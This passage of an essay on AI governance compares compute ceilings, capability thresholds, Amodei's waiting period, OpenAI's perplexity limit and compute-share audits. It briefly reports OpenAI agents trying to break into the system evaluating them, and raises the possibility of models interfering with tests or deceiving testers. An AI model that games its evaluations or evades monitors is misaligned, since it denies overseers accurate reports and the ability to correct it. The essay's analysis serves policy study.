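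An attack could also be based on a mistake. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. A data centre's purpose is even harder to judge from outside than a weapons factory's, since the same building could be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Bombing would also not stop small clusters that nobody had found.

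The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and has probably kept the number of nuclear states much lower than it would have been. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after announcing its withdrawal. The treaty survived because one more nuclear state did not make it pointless for everyone else. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so their treaty would have to prevent every attempt to build one. They acknowledge that leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between accepting that risk and leaving the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

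## Limiting capability instead of computing power

Governments would limit computing power because it roughly indicates how capable, and so how dangerous, a new model will be. They could instead try to limit capability itself, as the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI separately proposed on 30 November 2026. A capability limit would track the danger more closely than a FLOP ceiling, but it would be harder to check, especially between countries that don't trust each other.

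### Compute as a proxy for danger

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for using compute as a regulatory measure because developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it without seeing the model's weights, and a high threshold exempts companies and universities that cannot afford to reach it. But they recommend it only as a first filter, whereas a treaty ceiling would prohibit anyone from building a model that exceeds it.

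Sara Hooker, a researcher then at the AI company Cohere, doubts that compute works well even as a filter. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023, which did worse on standard tests than Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B, released in 2024. Training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training Llama about 7 × 10²³, by the formula C ≈ 6ND. The 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would therefore prohibit Falcon but allow Llama, subject to approval.

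Compute is an even poorer guide to what specialised models can do. A model that only generates video could exceed the ceiling without being able to write a computer program, while a small model trained on genetic sequences might help someone design a virus. To account for this, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, compared with a general threshold of 10²⁶.

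Thresholds also go out of date. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, objects that sample legislation from Anthropic defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, when actual frontier models take about a hundred times as much. But raising the threshold would not make it a better measure of danger, because smaller runs produce more capable models as methods improve. A single threshold cannot both catch dangerous models and spare ordinary companies for long, since the first requires lowering it over time and the second requires raising it as those companies use more compute.

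Lawmakers can partly solve this by adding other criteria. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed applying its 10²⁵ threshold only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, according to Quartz. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, proposes regulating companies whose yearly spending on AI research or compute passes a certain amount, instead of regulating models. EU officials can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers compute thresholds effective if a capable body updates them regularly and lawmakers combine them with other tools.

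These additions would improve a national law that decides which companies to supervise. They would do less for a treaty, because a secret government laboratory has no revenue to report and would hide its budget.

### Testing a model that already exists

MIRI chose to limit computing power because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. A regulator who waits to test the trained model may have to contain a dangerous system, including every copy of its weights.

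Inspectors could narrow this gap by testing partly trained copies of the model and stopping the training run when the results approached a threshold. Du and colleagues found that some abilities don't develop gradually, which this method relies on, so the tests would have to be frequent and the thresholds set cautiously.

A test also measures only what testers manage to get a model to do. Tools and scaffolds can raise a model's scores considerably, and someone might write a better scaffold a year after a regulator approves the model. The model might even interfere with the test. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei, writing about the attack on Hugging Face, described how OpenAI's agents tried to break into the system that was evaluating them.

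For many dangers, testing a model after training is soon enough. If a new model is good at writing malicious software, the company can keep it off the market and secure the weights. MIRI worries about a system that could escape or deceive its testers, in which case the first accurate test might come too late. A capability limit is therefore enough only if models show clear warning signs before they become that dangerous. A compute ceiling can work without warning signs, provided it is low enough.

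### Amodei's thresholds and waiting period

Amodei's essay of 30 November outlines a federal law for frontier companies. Much of it is meant to give the government better information. Companies would assess a model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, as Amodei proposed in June, when he compared such tests to those for aeroplanes. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as supervisors work inside banks.

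The law would also slow development. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safety measures a company must have before it crosses each one. If a model was too capable for the company's safeguards, the agency could block its training or deployment, even if the model posed no imminent risk. As a hypothetical example, the agency might forbid training a model that could break into well-defended networks until the company had shown that nobody could steal the model's weights. Amodei proposes no specific thresholds and leaves them to a qualified agency such as CAISSI, a US government body for AI safety, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out.

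He considered and rejected a compute rule that, according to UA.News, would have capped the computing power companies devote to making AI more capable. This differs from a run limit. He prefers thresholds, which would let a company with strong safeguards continue at full speed.

Amodei also wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to help develop the next one. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would probably be exempt. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

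The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds Anthropic's own trial version, a 14-day wait, absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous level. Waiting 14 days per generation would add 12 weeks in total, and waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The true delay would be shorter, because researchers would keep working during each wait with the previous model's help.

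The rule would need a precise definition of "significantly more capable". Otherwise a company could advance in many small steps, none of which triggered a wait. A better rule would compare each model with the last one to complete its waiting period. The exemption for safety work is another weakness, since a method that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful.

Outsiders cannot currently check the 14-day rule or the six-week training delay that Anthropic announced with it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original training date. The blog's author still believes the company did postpone something, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in an October filing to investors, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

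Embedded evaluators could check such rules if they had enough access. But thezvi finds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that written risk assessments would restrain a company that wanted to game them. Anthropic has written one safety document for California's law and keeps another for its own use.

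### OpenAI's limit relative to people

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, propose limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one with the goals its makers intended, if it were far beyond their understanding. The limit could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

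Developers would advance through a series of capability thresholds and have to show sufficient safeguards at each. The main test at the first threshold would be monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI chose monitorability because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

To compare models, the company suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is another way of expressing a model's loss, L:

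**perplexity = eᴸ**

A model with a perplexity of 7 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a large body of data, and that the other methods mainly put this intelligence to use. He published some of OpenAI's figures to encourage other companies to publish theirs.

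A perplexity limit would have two advantages over a compute ceiling. Developers watch the loss throughout pre-training, so they could stop when it reached the limit instead of testing the finished model. Officials also would not need to lower the limit every year as training methods improved, because a developer who found a way to reach the same loss with a third of the compute would have to stop after using that much.

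However, perplexity differs little between smaller and larger training runs. By the corrected version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would reach a perplexity of about 7.1 and one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP about 6.4, while no model could get below 6.2. The result also depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so inspectors would have to measure every model on the same secret text. Pachocki has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's figures also come from internal code that outsiders can't check (Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*).

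Perplexity is also a poor measure of how far AI exceeds people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3, which was not superintelligent. Perplexity can rank models against one another, but a limit relative to people would need some other test of what people and models can do.

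Altman called the proposal a high-level idea and said its details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company acknowledges in its statement that interpreting the standards would require some judgement. The statement does not specify where the first limit would be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it, and it gives governments no particular role. So far, the proposal is an invitation to other companies to agree on standards.

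### Rules for dividing up a company's chips

Governments could also let companies keep all their chips but limit how much of their computing goes into making AI more capable. The AI Futures Project's stopgap is an extreme version, under which companies would run models only for outside customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a milder version that limits research to a share of a company's computing.

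Each company would keep a database of everything its chips did, recording the type of work, user, model, data, kind of chip and hours of chip time. The company would convert different chips into a common unit, sort the work into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals. In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research takes 66% of a company's compute without the rule and 20% with it, while customers get 51%.

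*Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research. If so, cutting the share of compute used for research from 66% to 20% would make research about 45% slower. A developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents could put only 20,000 of them, rather than 66,000, into a training run the size of Grok 4's, so the run would take 289 days instead of 88.

The effect would fade if the company kept buying chips, because the rule limits research to a share of the company's computing power, not a fixed amount. If that computing power doubled every six months, research would regain its original amount of compute after about ten months. Limiting the world's stock of chips would prevent this, and so would lowering the permitted share each year.

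Dean and Larsen concede that ordinary record-keeping would not be good enough to verify a slowdown, because the rule would give companies a reason to mislabel their work. They think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that meant six percentage points of the total, a company allowed 20% might use 26% undetected, which would make its research about 14% faster than the rule was meant to allow. Auditors would also have to classify work for customers whose contracts forbid the company to record what they do, and some of those customers might be AI developers themselves.

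The same logs could help verify Amodei's waiting period, because they record which model did each piece of work. An inspector could search for research jobs that used a model before its waiting period ended.

Another possibility is to let companies carry on until AI does a certain amount of AI research. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has a plan like this, which would redirect resources once research automation passed a threshold. The rule would not restrict companies if automation stalled, but it would depend on a measurement that nobody knows how to make well. For example, Anthropic's index of Claude's share of its research relies on the company's own records and models. A company close to the threshold would have an incentive to overstate how much of the work its staff did.

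### Which rules could work between rivals

A domestic regulator can demand a company's logs, interview its employees and fine it for lying. Rival governments have much less power over each other. The next table compares the proposals with that in mind.

| Rule | When it takes effect | Who could check it | Between rival countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ceiling (Scher and colleagues) | Before training | Inspectors who monitor chips | Workable for large sites, weak for small hidden ones |
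| Capability thresholds (Amodei) | During training or before use | An agency that can test the model | Each would have to test the other's best models |
| Waiting period (Amodei) | After training | Evaluators inside the company | Would need access to research logs |
| Limit relative to people (OpenAI) | At each threshold | Not specified | Would need a shared measure |
| Share of compute (Dean and Larsen) | Continuously | Auditors of the company's logs | Would need a full register of chips |
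| Automation trigger (Institute for Progress) | When automation reaches a threshold | Whoever measures automation | Would need a measure both trust |

A government that agreed to a capability limit could show inspectors a weak model and keep a stronger one elsewhere. To rule this out, inspectors would have to know where the country's chips were and what they were being used for, which is the same information they need to enforce a compute limit. Testing a rival's best models would also reveal military and commercial secrets that counting chips does not. A treaty could use capability tests to decide which models at declared sites are safe, but it would almost certainly also need controls on chips.

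Amodei favours capability thresholds for American companies, but for China he wants export controls on chips and limits on remote access to data centres. In September he suggested that countries might agree to limit how fast AI systems improve themselves, and compared this to the SALT treaties that limited nuclear missiles. He thought such an agreement was only just possible.

### Objections to any slowdown

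In September, President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His administration has supported voluntary measures instead. The same month, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators.

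The worry about China is strongest if Chinese developers are close behind American ones. Hot Air cites a ranking that puts Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, just 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra. One ranking is weak evidence, but Amodei also believes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). If each 60-to-90-day wait delayed American companies by its full length, two or three waits would use up a six-month lead. The actual delay should be shorter, because the wait restricts only the use of the newest model in research. Supporters of a slowdown reply that export controls can hold China back in the meantime, and that a lead is of little use if the winner cannot control what it builds.

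Delaying AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, a year's delay would mean many more such deaths. He thinks progress would still seem fast under his plan. A capability limit has an advantage over a compute ceiling here, because a regulator could approve a large medical model after finding that it had no dangerous abilities.

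Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that protect it from competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made the charge in 2025, and it returned in October 2026 when someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that rules only large companies can afford to follow would let them shut out everyone else. Amodei replies that his law would apply entirely or mostly to frontier companies, so small ones would escape its costs. That would not help a company that hoped to become a frontier developer. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge because regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas the argument over AI is public.

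Le Pogam also points out that officials who could block a model would hold great power, and that Amodei explains how to control AI but not how to control the officials. Amodei also wants an antitrust exemption so that competing companies can agree on a pace, but companies could use such an agreement to avoid competing. Public rules, court review and a time limit on the exemption would reduce these risks. Doing nothing could also concentrate power, if one company's models improve themselves faster than anyone else's.

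In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) opposes pausing AI development because he thinks the world could resume it in a worse position. He is more open to adjusting its speed, but warns that nobody has agreed on what this would involve, so opponents attack plans that supporters don't endorse and supporters promise benefits that might not follow.

Others think the companies' proposals are much too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). This would be the simplest capability limit, but to enforce it, officials would have to recognise a superintelligence before anyone finished building it.

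### The talks between the United States and China

China's government also criticized Amodei's September essay. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Yet China's AI safety framework warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own development. The two governments may therefore share some of the concern, though neither has accepted a slowdown.

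After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China on superintelligence, with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China described the dialogue more modestly, as one on AI.

The incident channel would let one government warn the other about an AI system that had escaped or attacked a network. It doesn't limit training runs, data centres or chips, and it gives neither side a right to inspect the other's computers. The announced dialogue could cover such limits later, but the two governments had announced no agreement on them by the start of December 2026.

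Export controls would be a difficult subject in any such negotiation. Scher and colleagues would use access to chips to persuade countries such as China to accept inspectors. Amodei wants to keep the controls while the United States and China cooperate on safety, so under his plan the United States would have to offer something else.
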